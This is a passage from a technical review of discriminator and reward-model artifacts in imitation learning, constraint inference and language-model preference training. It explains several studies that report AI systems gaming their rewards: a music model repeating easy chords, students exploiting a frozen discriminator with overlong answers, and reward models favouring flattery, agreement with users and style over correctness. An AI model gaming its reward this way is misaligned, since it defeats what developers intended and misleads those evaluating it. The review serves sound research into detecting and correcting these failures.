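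| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robot that can stop instantly | 0% | 0% | 80.6% | 86.2% |
| Inverted pendulum | 0.2% | 0.6% | 99.8% | 99.4% |
| Car with fixed speed | 1.8% | 0.3% | 97.6% | 99.6% |
| Quadrotor near the ground | 17.1% | 1.5% | 77.2% | 98.0% |

The learned labels worked nearly as well as the true ones on the pendulum and the car, but much worse on the quadrotor. Two earlier methods for learning barrier functions from demonstrations did even worse on the quadrotor, with collisions in 66% and 75% of runs. The learned labels did poorly on it partly because of a shortcut that replaced the filter with a coarse search over actions until the last round. Without the shortcut, collisions fell to 9.3%.

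The results also depend heavily on the threshold for calling a state unsafe, which the researchers set between 0.3 and 0.6 depending on the system. They suggest choosing the threshold by performance on validation data, which requires a way to recognise failures. A builder who turned to demonstrations because the rule was hard to write down may not have one.

### The demonstrator's limits and the learner's mistakes

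On a map of a learned constraint, a tube can look like the delivery robot's false ban on the walls, since both cover places where nothing has gone wrong yet. But the tube comes from the expert's machine and remains even when the learner is perfect, whereas the ban disappears once the learner is skilled. The ban also gets in the way of deliveries, while the lemma shows that the tube does not reduce reward on the expert's own machine.

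The barrier-function experiments were designed to keep the learner's mistakes small. The learner was a given controller with a safety filter on top, and the experts used the same controller with a correct filter, so the two drove alike except where a filter intervened. The researchers warn that if an expert departs from that controller for some other reason, the learned constraint will again forbid safe states.

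The demonstrator's limits can include those of the person controlling it. Suppose the delivery robot drives at 1.5 m/s and brakes at 1.5 m/s², so it needs 0.75 metres to stop. The person steers over a video link and reacts 0.4 seconds late, which adds 0.6 metres. The person therefore has to start braking at least 1.35 metres before the stair edge, and the learned constraint will forbid driving towards the edge at full speed within that distance. A robot that brakes without the delay could safely continue at full speed for another 0.6 metres. Demonstrations over a faster link could reduce this extra margin, but more training for the learner won't.

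## Discriminators used as rewards in imitation learning

In imitation learning, the builders have the expert's recordings but no known reward, so they train the learner to raise the discriminator's score. An artifact in that score therefore changes the task itself. In constraint inference, the reward is known, and a false constraint only rules out some ways of obtaining it.

### The GAIL loop

GAIL, the method of Ho and Ermon, repeats three steps:

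1. Run the current policy and record what it does.
2. Adjust the discriminator slightly, so that it separates these runs from the expert's more accurately.
3. Adjust the policy slightly, so that its behaviour scores higher with the discriminator.

Write D for the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a state and action came from the expert, which is one minus the output p used earlier. The reward, as *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) states it, is

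r = −log(1 − D).

An ideal discriminator outputs E/(E + L), where E and L are again the visitation frequencies of the expert and the learner, so the reward equals log(1 + E/L). The reward is zero where the expert never goes and log 2, or 0.69, where the expert and the learner go equally often. The clumsy delivery robot would receive 0.94 per step on the open floor, 0.18 along the walls and 0 at the stair edge.

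The low reward along the walls is useful here because the builders want the robot to imitate the person, who stays away from the walls. The score becomes a false constraint only if someone keeps it as a rule about where robots may go.

Ho and Ermon prove that the ideal loop minimises a standard measure of the gap between the two sets of visitation frequencies. They don't want an exact match, because with a limited number of recordings, most of the expert's measured frequencies are zero. An exact match would keep the learner out of all those states only for lack of data.

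On simulated robots, their policies almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance, even with few demonstrations. But the experts were trained policies, and the discriminator received physical measurements instead of images. In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) trained more than 500,000 agents and concluded that artificial demonstrations do not represent human ones well. Methods tested only on artificial demonstrations may therefore do badly with recordings of people.

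### Why the reward can get worse as the learner improves

As the learner improves, its useful differences from the expert shrink, so the discriminator has to rely more on artifacts to tell the two apart. Żołna and colleagues point out that the rewards then become uninformative and the learner can lose skills it already had.

Suppose again that the person does 5% of the driving at night and the robot does half, and that the camera image shows the lighting. If lighting doesn't depend on place, the ideal discriminator gives these rewards per step:

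| Situation | Clumsy robot | Robot that drives like the person |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Open floor, day | 1.38 | 1.06 |
| Walls, day | 0.32 | 1.06 |
| Open floor, night | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Walls, night | 0.02 | 0.10 |

While the robot is still clumsy, it earns more on the open floor than along the walls, by 1.06 during the day but only 0.13 at night, so it learns much less from its night driving. Once it drives like the person, its reward depends only on the time of day. A flawless delivery at night then earns 0.10 per step, less than the 0.32 it used to earn for scraping a wall by day, and the robot can't raise that reward by driving differently.

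In practice, discriminator rewards are also noisy. *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* (2025) describes an experiment that stopped updating a policy but continued to train its discriminator. The rewards were unstable even though the policy's behaviour was no longer changing.

### Two irrelevant blocks

Żołna and colleagues provided the main experimental evidence in 2019. They used simulated robot arms that had to lift, stack or insert objects, and for each task they collected 100 demonstrations from people who steered the arm by hand. The discriminator took single camera frames as input. Each attempt lasted 200 steps and scored one point for every step on which the task was complete, but the learner never received these points.

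GAIL could learn to lift a red block from an otherwise empty table. When the researchers added a blue and a green block, which had nothing to do with the task, all versions of GAIL did much worse. Copying the human actions by supervised learning worked about as well as before.

The discriminator had memorised where the blocks lay at the start of each of the 100 demonstrations. The learner's attempts began with the blocks in other positions, so the discriminator could perfectly distinguish the learner's frames from demonstration frames, however well the arm moved. General-purpose regularisation, which discourages a network from fitting fine detail, can't prevent this, because the position of the red block matters and the discriminator has to be able to detect block positions in the image.

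Three further experiments support this explanation. In one, the researchers drew the learner's starting positions from the demonstrations, so that positions no longer showed whether data came from the learner or the demonstrations. GAIL did much better, although neither the task nor the algorithm had changed. This is the most direct evidence that the memorised positions had caused its poor performance.

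The discriminator then scored 25 human demonstrations from outside its training set. Its scores approached 1 for the training demonstrations but were below 0.5 for the new ones, which means it classified them as the learner's. A person doing the task correctly would therefore have earned a low reward.

They also replaced the discriminator with an "oracle" that always gave 1 to the expert's frames and 0 to the learner's, as a discriminator would if it had found an artifact that perfectly separated the two. The learner's training memory included the demonstrations, so it could still learn something from the rewarded frames. On the plain lifting task, the learner reached about half the score of the researchers' method. With the extra blocks, it scored below 5.

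The researchers' method, Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning (TRAIL), scored about 180 with the extra blocks. GAIL scored about 30, even with an early-stopping rule they had added to help it. Without the extra blocks, TRAIL scored about 155 and GAIL about 165, so TRAIL's advantage appeared only when there was something irrelevant to memorise.

### Training the discriminator to ignore a difference

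TRAIL needs two additional sets of frames, one from the expert and one from the learner, that differ only in irrelevant ways. The researchers used the first ten frames of every attempt. The arm has hardly moved by then, so anything that separates the two sets must come from the starting conditions or the recording. Write G for the usual training objective, the sum of log D over the expert's frames and log(1 − D) over the learner's. The discriminator maximises

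G(all frames) − G(early frames),

where the second term applies only while the discriminator classifies at least half of the early frames correctly. Training thus rewards it for separating the two sources in general and penalises it for separating them before anything has happened.

Using 1 to 20 early frames worked well, and performance gradually fell with more, presumably because later frames contain some of the behaviour the discriminator should judge. Frames from an arm that moved at random in both settings worked about as well as early frames. Changing the gripper's colour in the demonstrations made GAIL perform worse, but TRAIL still worked.

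The early-stopping rule addresses the loss of useful differences between learner and expert late in a successful attempt. The researchers ended an attempt once its score had stayed above its running median for ten consecutive steps. This kept successful frames rare in the learner's data while they remained common in the expert's, so the discriminator could still use success to identify the expert. The rule helped on simple tasks but failed on harder ones. Stopping according to the true task score worked better still, but anyone who had that score would have little need for a discriminator.

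To use TRAIL, the designer must know of frames in which every difference between demonstrator and learner is irrelevant, but doesn't need to list all the artifacts. For the delivery robot, these could be the first frames of each trip, at the charging station. They would show the lighting, so the discriminator would learn to ignore it. It wouldn't learn to ignore artifacts that appear only later, such as office doors that are open when the person drives and shut when the robot does. It would also still give low scores along the walls, because scraping is behaviour that doesn't occur at the station. TRAIL therefore suits differences in recording conditions, but a builder who wanted a constraint would still need another way to deal with the learner's clumsiness.

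TRAIL also relied on random changes to the images during training, such as shifts in brightness and small rotations. Without them, its score with the extra blocks fell from about 180 to about 10.

Another option is to leave the artifact out of the input. In its main experiments, *TAD* (2026), which trains robot policies from a teacher's recordings, gives the discriminator only the robot's joint positions in a single frame, so lighting can't affect the score. But a single position doesn't show the direction of movement, so a robot backing away from the stair edge would look the same as one rolling towards it.

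The cause of a weak reward can be hard to establish. Sohm, Ramachandran and D'Andrea (2026), in *KlaskTron-IL*, ran GAIL on a tabletop game in which two magnetic pegs compete for a ball. When they varied only the distance between peg and ball, the discriminator's score sensibly rose as the peg came closer. The rise was steady but only from 0.50 to 0.52, and the policy learned to sit passively near the centre. The policy could move its peg five times as fast as the expert and nearly always did, so the discriminator may have relied on speed alone. But the discriminator was right only 55% to 60% of the time, which is surprisingly low if speed distinguished the learner from the expert. The researchers don't claim to have settled the cause.

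### Rewards that discourage finishing

A discriminator's reward can mislead the learner even when the data contains no artifact. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) traced one such problem to how training treats the end of an attempt. The learner receives a reward at every step until the attempt ends and implicitly receives zero after that. Because the reward, −log(1 − D), is never negative, a learner that finishes gives up any further reward.

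Their example has three states, which can stand for a charging station, a junction and an office door. The person drives from the station to the junction and then to the door. The robot drives to the junction, returns to the station, then drives to the junction again and on to the door. Half of the steps in each record lead from the station to the junction, so D is 0.5 there and the reward is 0.69. The step to the door makes up half of the person's record and a quarter of the robot's, so D is 2/3 and the reward is 1.10. The person never turns back, so the reward for returning to the station is 0.

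The direct delivery gets a reward of 0.69 + 1.10 = 1.79, and the delivery with the detour gets 0.69 + 0 + 0.69 + 1.10 = 2.48. A discriminator that estimates exactly how often each driver takes each action therefore rewards the robot more for taking the detour than for copying the person.

Some builders use log D instead, which is never positive. Every step then lowers the total reward, so the learner gains by ending the attempt quickly, by any means. Suppose D is 0.3 for the robot's ordinary steps and 0.01 for the stair edge. A 20-step delivery earns 20 × log 0.3, or about −24. If the robot drives over the edge on its third step and the attempt ends there, it earns about −7. Training would favour the fall, even though the discriminator correctly gives the stair edge by far the lowest D.

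This bias can also make a discriminator look better than it is. Kostrikov and colleagues trained a simulated one-legged robot with a discriminator that had learned nothing and output 0.5 for every input. The robot still reached about a third of the expert's score, because a constant positive reward rewards it for staying upright, which is much of the task. A good result on such a task is therefore weak evidence that the discriminator has learned what the expert does.

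The fix adds an artificial "finished" state to the records of both the expert and the learner. Each attempt enters this state when it ends and stays there, and the discriminator learns a reward for it as it does for any other state. If the records continue long after each delivery, both drivers spend nearly all their time in the finished state, where the reward is about 0.69 per step. The robot with the detour now makes the trip from station to junction twice as often as the person, so the reward for that trip falls to 0.41, while the reward for the step to the door is 0.69. Over the first four steps, the direct delivery earns 0.41 + 0.69 + 0.69 + 0.69 = 2.48, and the delivery with the detour earns 0.41 + 0 + 0.41 + 0.69, or about 1.50.

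The fix worked in a test with a simulated arm that had to reach for a block or push it as quickly as possible. Given 600 human demonstrations, the algorithm failed completely with the usual positive reward and no finished state, while the corrected version soon learned to imitate the people.

### From score to reward

An ideal discriminator yields the log density ratio ℓ = log(E/L), and designers must choose a formula to convert it into a reward. Two options are −log(1 − D) and log D. Chirra and colleagues argued in 2025 that researchers had worked hard on estimating the ratio but neglected this conversion. They had a language model write candidate formulas, trained a policy with each, and kept the formulas whose policies came closest to the expert. After 200 candidates on one simple video game, the best was ½ · sigmoid(ℓ) · (tanh ℓ + 1), which they call DAIL.

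The table compares this formula with older ones, including those of AIRL and FAIRL, two variants of GAIL. At ℓ = −2, the learner does something about seven times as often as the expert.

| Reward | Formula | ℓ = −2 | ℓ = 0 | ℓ = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GAIL | log(1 + e^ℓ) | 0.13 | 0.69 | 2.13 |
| Always negative (log D) | −log(1 + e^−ℓ) | −2.13 | −0.69 | −0.13 |
| AIRL | ℓ | −2 | 0 | 2 |
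| FAIRL | −ℓ · e^ℓ | 0.27 | 0 | −14.78 |
| DAIL | ½ · sigmoid(ℓ) · (tanh ℓ + 1) | 0.002 | 0.25 | 0.86 |

During training, most of the learner's behaviour had ratios between −1 and 0, and ratios near −2 indicated almost random behaviour. GAIL's reward there is still 0.13, about a fifth of its reward for matching the expert, whereas DAIL's is almost zero. The researchers think this gives the policy a cleaner signal. DAIL beat the older formulas on two other games. It also did better on most measures across five simulated robots, though AIRL had a slightly higher median score. AIRL and log D did badly on the games, probably because their mostly negative rewards encouraged the policy to end the game early.

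A better formula for converting the ratio into a reward can't remove an artifact, because the ratio is its only input. If scraping a wall and driving in the dark have the same ratio, they get the same reward under every formula in the table. Filtering out low ratios can even do harm. When the clumsy robot drives correctly on the open floor at night, GAIL gives it 0.15 per step, but DAIL gives it 0.003, as if it were moving at random. DAIL's reward is also never negative, so it too can favor longer episodes. In the three-state example, the total reward is 1.03 for the delivery with the detour and 0.78 for the direct one.

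### Comparing several experts

When demonstrations come from several people or places, the differences between them can help identify artifacts. *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations* (2024) shows that pooling several experts under one label introduces spurious correlations, which the learned reward then absorbs. Ovinnikov and Buhmann had earlier proposed a penalty that favours features whose connection with the label "expert" is the same in every dataset.

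For each dataset e, they multiply the discriminator's output by a number w and check whether moving w away from 1 would reduce the error. The discriminator minimises the sum over datasets of

error_e + λ · (slope of error_e with respect to w, at w = 1)²,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose one person drives the delivery robot only by day and another drives half the time at night, as the learner does. Brightness helps to identify the first person but not the second. A discriminator that relies on it is too cautious on one dataset and too confident on the other, so the slopes aren't zero and the penalty rises.

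The penalty only works if the artifact varies between datasets. If both people drive only by day, brightness is as stable as any real difference, so the penalty doesn't remove it. The same applies to the walls, which every careful driver avoids. This is fine if the builder wants the robot to imitate these drivers, but a constraint based on this discriminator would still forbid the walls.

Ovinnikov and Buhmann first tested the penalty on a simple navigation task in which each expert passed through a different intermediate point. They report a consistent benefit, but the penalty improved the average score in only 16 of the 32 combinations of method, penalty strength and training schedule they tried. On four simulated walking and running robots, the average score was higher with the penalty in all 16 comparisons, though many of the gains were small relative to the variation between runs. They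 didn't plant an artifact in the robot data or check whether the penalty had removed one, so the higher scores could have another cause.

### When flagging every difference helps

In some tasks, the builders want to discourage departures from the expert's data. In *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction*, Wu, Brade and colleagues (2025) trained a model to play chords along with a live melody without knowing which notes would come next. They first trained it on existing songs and then used reinforcement learning, with a reward for chords that fit the melody. The model learned to keep repeating a few simple chords, which scored well. This is reward hacking, which means raising the score without doing what the score was meant to measure. One musician complained about an earlier system with the same fault, saying "it just keeps giving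 me the same two chords".

The researchers added a discriminator that compares the model's chord sequences with those in real songs, and gave the model a reward of −log(1 − D) in addition to the reward for harmony. They also trained a version without the discriminator to isolate its effect. The harmony figure is the share of melody notes that belong to the chord playing at the time. The diversity score estimates how many distinct patterns the chord sequences contain.

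| Test songs | Harmony | Diversity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Without the discriminator | 0.476 | 20.8 |
| With the discriminator | 0.497 | 26.6 |
| Chords in the real songs | 0.727 | 27.9 |

Diversity rose almost to the level of the real songs, and harmony improved slightly. Twelve experienced musicians also played with the new model, the earlier system and a version without reinforcement learning. They gave the new model the highest average ratings, and rated it significantly above the earlier system for how quickly it adapted and how much control they felt they had. The comparison with the earlier system is less controlled, because that system also had different training data.

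The same kind of discriminator that ruined the block-lifting task helped here for three reasons. The researchers wanted to remove the model's repetition, which was also the feature that best distinguished its output from the songs. The model also fully controlled what the discriminator received, since it wrote every chord. Żołna and colleagues had noted that image generators have this control, unlike robots, which can't choose where the blocks lie or how bright the room is. Finally, a separate reward covered the task, so the discriminator didn't have to define good accompaniment alone. If it wrongly penalised an unusual but pleasant chord sequence, the model lost some variety but could still follow the melody.

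The researchers also kept the discriminator weak. After a short warm-up, they updated it only when the model's recent average reward from it was above 1, which corresponds to a D of about 0.63. The discriminator therefore improved only after the model had largely caught up with it, and it couldn't learn to reject everything.

Doubling the weight on the discriminator's reward, however, lowered harmony from 0.497 to 0.456, because the model matched the style of the songs at the expense of the melody. When the researchers removed hand-written penalties for faults such as invalid output and long silences, the model exploited the remaining rewards with sequences that weren't valid chords, even though the discriminator was still in place. Giving the discriminator the melody as well as the chords also worsened the results, with harmony at 0.467 and diversity at 23.5. The researchers suspect that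 the discriminator had begun to memorise particular pairs of melody and chords, much as the one in the lifting task had memorised the positions of the blocks.

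## Reward models and discriminators for language models

Nobody can write a formula that defines a good answer to every question, so developers train a reward model on pairs of answers, with one in each pair marked as better, and then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model can fit its training pairs by learning what makes an answer good, but if the better and worse answers tend to have different authors, it can also fit them by learning to recognise the author.

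### Fitting scores to pairs

Raters find it easier to compare two answers than to grade one. In an example from *From Approximation to Emergence*, a rater may not know whether an answer deserves 7.3 or 8.1 but can confidently pick the more accurate of two. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of comparisons, turns scores into probabilities for such choices. If the reward model gives answer y to prompt x the score r(x, y), the probability that y₁ is better than y₂ is

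σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(d) = 1/(1 + e^−d).

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% probability of being chosen, while a gap of 2 gives the higher-scored answer an 88% probability. Training minimises the average of −log(probability of the recorded choice). A pair with equal scores adds 0.69 to this loss, and a pair in which the chosen answer scores 2 higher adds 0.13. Since the loss depends only on gaps, a score is meaningful only in comparison with the score of another answer to the same prompt.

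The loss is the same whether a person read both answers and chose one or the builders assumed that one source always writes the better answer.

### The ideal score when the author determines the label

Suppose the builders do make that assumption, so that one source writes every preferred answer and another writes every rejected one. Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, prove what the ideal score then is. Write τ(y) for the probability that the preferred source gives answer y to a certain prompt, and q(y) for the probability that the rejected source does. For any two answers i and j, the data contains i as the preferred answer and j as the rejected one with probability τ(i)q(j), and the reverse with probability τ(j)q(i). If the score gap between them is d = r(i) − r(j), these two cases contribute

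τ(i)q(j) log(1 + e^−d) + τ(j)q(i) log(1 + e^d)

to the loss. This is smallest when d = log(τ(i)/q(i)) − log(τ(j)/q(j)), and a single score achieves that for every pair of answers at once:

r(x, y) = log(τ(y)/q(y)) + c(x).

This is the log density ratio of the ideal discriminator, apart from the term c(x), which is the same for all answers to a prompt. As with the delivery robot, the score depends only on how often each source does something, so it can reflect a source's habits as easily as the quality of its answers.

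In an invented example, a larger model writes the preferred answers and is correct 80% of the time, while a smaller model writes the rejected ones and is correct 60% of the time. The larger model uses bold headings in 90% of its answers and the smaller one in 10%, whether or not the answer is correct. The ideal score is 0.98 higher for a correct answer than for a wrong one, because log(0.8/0.6) − log(0.2/0.4) = 0.98. By the same calculation, it is 4.39 higher for an answer with bold headings than for one without. A wrong answer with headings therefore scores 3.41 more than a correct answer without them, and the reward model assigns a 97% probability to the wrong answer being the better of the two. Collecting more pairs doesn't help, because the formula assumes unlimited data.

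### Pairs from two fixed models

Curci and colleagues derive a simpler result for one feature at a time. If the two sources show some feature at rates p₁ and p₂, a classifier that receives only that feature can identify the preferred answer with accuracy

½ + ½ |p₁ − p₂|.

In the example above, that is 90% for bold headings and 60% for correctness. Gaps within a topic can also be larger than the overall rates suggest. If the larger model uses more headings in maths and fewer in code, these differences may cancel out overall, but headings still reveal the author once the topic is known.

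They then tested the recipe in which the larger of two models writes every preferred answer. The developers of the open model Olmo 3, among others, use this recipe. It trains the language model directly on the pairs, using a method that *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced. The method scores an answer y to a prompt x by β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) instead of using a separate reward model. Here π is the model in training, π_ref is a copy from before training and β is a constant. Fitting this score to the pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss changes the model itself, so any feature that distinguishes the preferred answers from the rejected ones directly affects its behaviour.

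The researchers started from an existing dataset in which a language model had ranked answers from many models. They kept the prompts, replaced the answers with ones from a single pair of models, and trained small language models on each version of the dataset. The last column below averages the change in benchmark scores, in percentage points, over the four models they trained on every version.

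| Who wrote the answers (preferred / rejected) | Preferred answer is longer | Median difference in characters | Change in benchmark score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Many models, ranked by a judge | 55% | 64 | +2.5 |
| Qwen3 4B / 0.6B | 82% | 510 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3 32B / 0.6B | 81% | 524 | +0.1 |
| Gemma2 27B / 9B | 87% | 723 | +0.5 |
| Olmo2 7B / 1B | 48% | 0 | +0.5 |
| Olmo2 32B / 1B | 44% | −8 | +1.0 |

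Every pair did much worse than the original data. Differences in length explain at most part of this, because the Olmo2 pairs have almost none and still fell well short. Formatting distinguishes the authors in those pairs. For one Olmo2 pair, the researchers gave a simple classifier only eleven formatting features, such as bold text and numbered lists, from answers to school maths problems. It ranked a random preferred answer above a random rejected one 83% of the time. For another pair, which they chose to show how extreme the problem can be, it did so 100% of the time.

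The trained models also learned to separate preferred from rejected answers more accurately on single-pair data, by about 27%, but their benchmark scores didn't improve to match. Curci and colleagues interpret this as reward hacking, in which the trained models exploit the habits of the models that wrote the answers. The 27% gain alone wouldn't establish this, because the pairs would also be easier to separate if the 32-billion-parameter model simply beat the 0.6-billion one more consistently. In that case, however, the trained models should have learned more from the data, and they learned less.

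To test whether using only two models to write the answers was the problem, the researchers drew answers from nine models in three tiers of ability. They always preferred the answer from the higher tier, again without a judge. The average gain rose to 1.0 points, from 0.4 for the average single pair, but this only equals the best single pair and is less than half the gain from the original data. So a judge that compares the actual answers probably adds something that a variety of models doesn't. The researchers never removed the formatting differences and retrained, which would have directly tested their explanation.

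### Pairs that people have judged

When people choose the better answer, the author no longer determines the label, so the theorem doesn't apply exactly. Authorship can still predict the label, because some models write better answers than others.

Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, studied memorization using PRISM, a dataset in which about 1,400 people rated answers from 21 language models. They trained separate copies of the same small reward model on 25 random subsets of the data, with each pair of answers in 20 subsets and missing from five. They compared how well the model handled each pair with and without training on it, then tested whether the result could be predicted from the dataset's metadata and 84 features of the text, including length, politeness and emotional tone.

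The strongest predictor was which models had written the two answers, even though the reward model received only the text. The reward models strongly favoured answers from particular models, roughly the same ones that people favoured. When a person had preferred the answer from a usually unpopular model, the reward models often got the pair wrong unless they had trained on it. Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that the reward models link the writing model's quirks with people's preferences and memorise the exceptions.

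If a model usually writes better answers, its style is real evidence that an answer is good. But this evidence is least useful in reinforcement learning, where developers most need the reward model, because a single language model writes all the answers being compared. By relying on style, the reward model can then only favour whichever answer happens to resemble a popular model's.

Tests of reward models have the same weakness when they mix outputs from different authors. *IsoVRBench* (2026) examines benchmarks of people's preferences between AI-generated videos. A predictor given only the identities of the two systems that made the videos got 74.1% to 78.2% of the preferences right, and on each benchmark it beat VideoReward, the strongest reward model in the comparison. *Style over Substance* (2026) reports a similar result for written descriptions of emotions. A predictor given only the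 authors' identities scored 65.5, against 66.5 for a trained judge given the text, and a simple word-based classifier identified a description's author 99.5% of the time. A high score on such a benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a reward model can judge content.

### Sensitivity to style in current reward models

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, looked for this effect in five finished reward models, four of them close to the best available. They calculated how much probability each of ten open language models assigns, per byte of text, to each of 4,800 answers written by a wide range of language models. From each model's value for an answer, they subtracted the median for the other nine. This removes whatever makes a text probable under any model, such as common words, and leaves what is typical of that model. They correlated these differences with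 the reward models' scores.

The average correlation, ignoring sign, was only 0.08 to 0.12, but every reward model had correlations of 0.2 to 0.4, positive or negative, with some individual language models. The researchers estimate that this kind of style accounts for 4% to 16% of the variation in how a reward model ranks answers in those cases.

These figures don't separate style from quality. If one model's typical answers are better, a faultless reward model would also show a positive correlation with that model. Results from *RewardBench 2* (2025) are harder to explain this way. Developers usually build a reward model on top of an existing language model, and the paper compares how reward models built on different language models score the same answers. Each slightly favoured answers from the language model it was built on. Differences in quality can't explain this, because all the reward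 models scored the same answers.

Fein and colleagues also studied more familiar faults. When a correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure", the reward models' accuracy dropped by 22.6% on average. On questions they could otherwise get right, the reward models favoured a wrong answer suggested by the user 24% to 63% of the time, depending on the model.

### Preferences that people don't share

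A reward model that favors long or neatly formatted answers may have correctly learned what people like. Checking this requires asking people about the same answers. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) did this in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* for five features: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user and vagueness.

A language model rewrote each answer to exaggerate one feature, then rewrote the result back into a plain version. Since both versions had been rewritten, any side effects of rewriting should largely cancel out. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 such pairs. Four reward models, all trained on the same public dataset, and three commercial language models acting as judges evaluated the same pairs.

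The reward models' choice conflicted with the majority of the people in 39.4% of cases, compared with about 50% for random guessing. The rate was above 50% for vagueness and jargon, but only about 15% for list formatting, which people also liked. Some conflict is unavoidable because the two versions have nearly the same content and three people's votes on such a pair are noisy, but noise can't explain the direction of the errors. Across the five features, having more of the feature had an average correlation of +0.36 with a reward model's choice and −0.12 with people's.

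Bharadwaj and colleagues traced part of this to the training data. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, when only one answer contained jargon, people chose that answer 54.4% of the time. When only one used list formatting, they chose it 65.5% of the time. People may have preferred the answers with jargon for other reasons, such as the greater expertise those answers showed, but the reward model learned to reward the jargon itself, far more strongly than the data justified.

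The reward models were then retrained with added pairs in which the originally preferred answer beats a version of the rejected answer with an exaggerated feature. This lowered the rate of conflict from 39.4% to 32.5%. Most of the improvement came from vagueness and jargon, while the rate rose by 4.7 points for list formatting and 3.8 points for agreement with the user. The reward models had not overvalued either of those two features before retraining, so the extra pairs made them undervalue both.

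Overcorrection can also happen outside the laboratory. Fein and colleagues gave reward models wrong answers to maths problems and both short and long versions of correct answers. An older model favoured long answers. Several newer ones, whose developers had tried to remove that preference, penalised length so much that they more often chose a wrong answer over a long correct one. Builders who penalise a known artifact should therefore also check for the opposite error.

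Fein and colleagues removed much of the length effect after training. They subtracted the reward model's average internal activations on short answers from its average on long ones, then removed the resulting direction from the activations before the model computed its score. This hardly changed overall accuracy. The method also worked for expressions of uncertainty, but not for agreement with users, where it reduced helpful agreement along with the harmful kind. They think sensitivity to particular models' styles is similarly hard to remove, because it is entangled with content. In *DynaCF*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) intervene during training instead. They make superficial changes to the answers in a pair and give the pair less weight if the reward model's preference shifts.

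### A discriminator as the reward model

Sometimes the builders want the reward model to recognise the author. In distillation, they train a smaller model, the student, to imitate a stronger one, the teacher. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, did this with OpenAI's GPT-5-Chat as the teacher, which supplies text but not the probabilities behind it. Their method, Generative Adversarial Distillation (GAD), is essentially the GAIL loop with a Bradley–Terry loss:

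1. The student writes eight answers to a prompt that the teacher has also answered.
2. The discriminator scores them, and reinforcement learning makes the student more likely to write answers like those with above-average scores.
3. The discriminator trains on the same answers, so that it scores the teacher's answer above each of the student's.

Before the loop starts, the student trains for one pass through the data to copy the teacher's answers, and the discriminator also gets some initial training. Final scores were lower without this preparation.

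Ye and colleagues also tried leaving out step 3. They trained a discriminator against a fixed copy of the student, froze the discriminator, and used it as an ordinary reward model. After about 300 steps of reinforcement learning, the student was exploiting it with answers of up to 1,300 tokens (words or parts of words). The teacher's answers to test prompts from the same source average about 330 tokens. When the discriminator kept training, they found no such failure over thousands of steps.

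The density ratio suggests why. The frozen discriminator had probably never trained on a 1,300-token answer from either author, so its score for one was an extrapolation, like the robot classifier's output for a place that neither driver visits. If the teacher's answers had usually been slightly longer, the discriminator would favour much longer ones. A discriminator that keeps training receives those answers as negatives and learns to score them low. The review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the general problem that a reward model can predict well on the answers it was fitted to and fail on the answers that optimisation produces. By 2023, Gao and colleagues had already fitted scaling laws to the over-optimisation of reward models.

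"Stable" needs some qualification, because on the main test set all five students trained with GAD wrote answers 11% to 36% longer than before, and longer than the teacher's. Students that only copied the teacher's answers stayed within about 3% of its length. Ye and colleagues still had to watch for this problem, and they only reported saved versions of each student whose answer length was in an acceptable range. *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (2026) reports strong growth in length under standard adversarial distillation, and its own method stayed closer to the teacher's length than GAD did.

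The students' answers still improved, as judged by a language model that compared them with reference answers on a scale where 50 means equal quality. GAD raised the largest student's score from 50.0 to 52.1, slightly above the teacher's 51.7, while copying alone raised it to 50.6. In nearly all comparisons, human raters preferred the GAD student more than half the time and the alternative less than 30% of the time. Giving a student a larger discriminator made the results slightly worse. The researchers attributed this to a loss of balance between the two, which is consistent with the music study, where a deliberately weak discriminator worked well.

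### Forgetting earlier failures

GAD's discriminator trains only on the newest student's answers, which Ma and colleagues identified as a weakness in September 2026. Suppose the student often invents facts, then after an update mostly refuses to answer. The discriminator now trains mostly on refusals, with almost no examples to teach it to penalize invented facts, although the student could easily start inventing them again. The delivery robot's classifier lost its evidence about the stair edge in the same way once the robot stopped going there.

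The remedy is to keep the 4,096 most recent comparisons and draw half of each discriminator training batch from them. The old answers replace new ones, so the amount of training stays the same, and the student still learns only from the scores of its new answers.

They illustrate the effect with two possible answers, A and B. The teacher gives A 80% of the time and the current student gives it 20% of the time. With only fresh answers, the ideal score gap in favour of A is

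log(0.8/0.2) − log(0.2/0.8) = log 16 ≈ 2.77.

Suppose that recent students gave A half of the time. Mixing old and new answers equally, A makes up 35% of the negatives and B 65%, so the gap is

log(0.8/0.35) − log(0.2/0.65) ≈ 2.01.

The score still favours A, but it reacts less to one student's temporary habit.

The same arithmetic shows a drawback of mixing in stored answers. Suppose the student now matches the teacher exactly and gives A 80% of the time, while the stored answers are still split evenly. With only fresh answers the gap would correctly be 0, but with the mixture it is 0.77, so training keeps pushing the student to give A more often than the teacher does. This is acceptable if B is an invented fact, but if B is a harmless phrase that earlier students overused, the discriminator keeps penalising it needlessly. Constraint learning has the same problem when it pools data from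 rounds in which the learner still performed poorly. The store limits the problem by holding only about 16 steps' worth of comparisons, which also limits how long it can retain a real failure.

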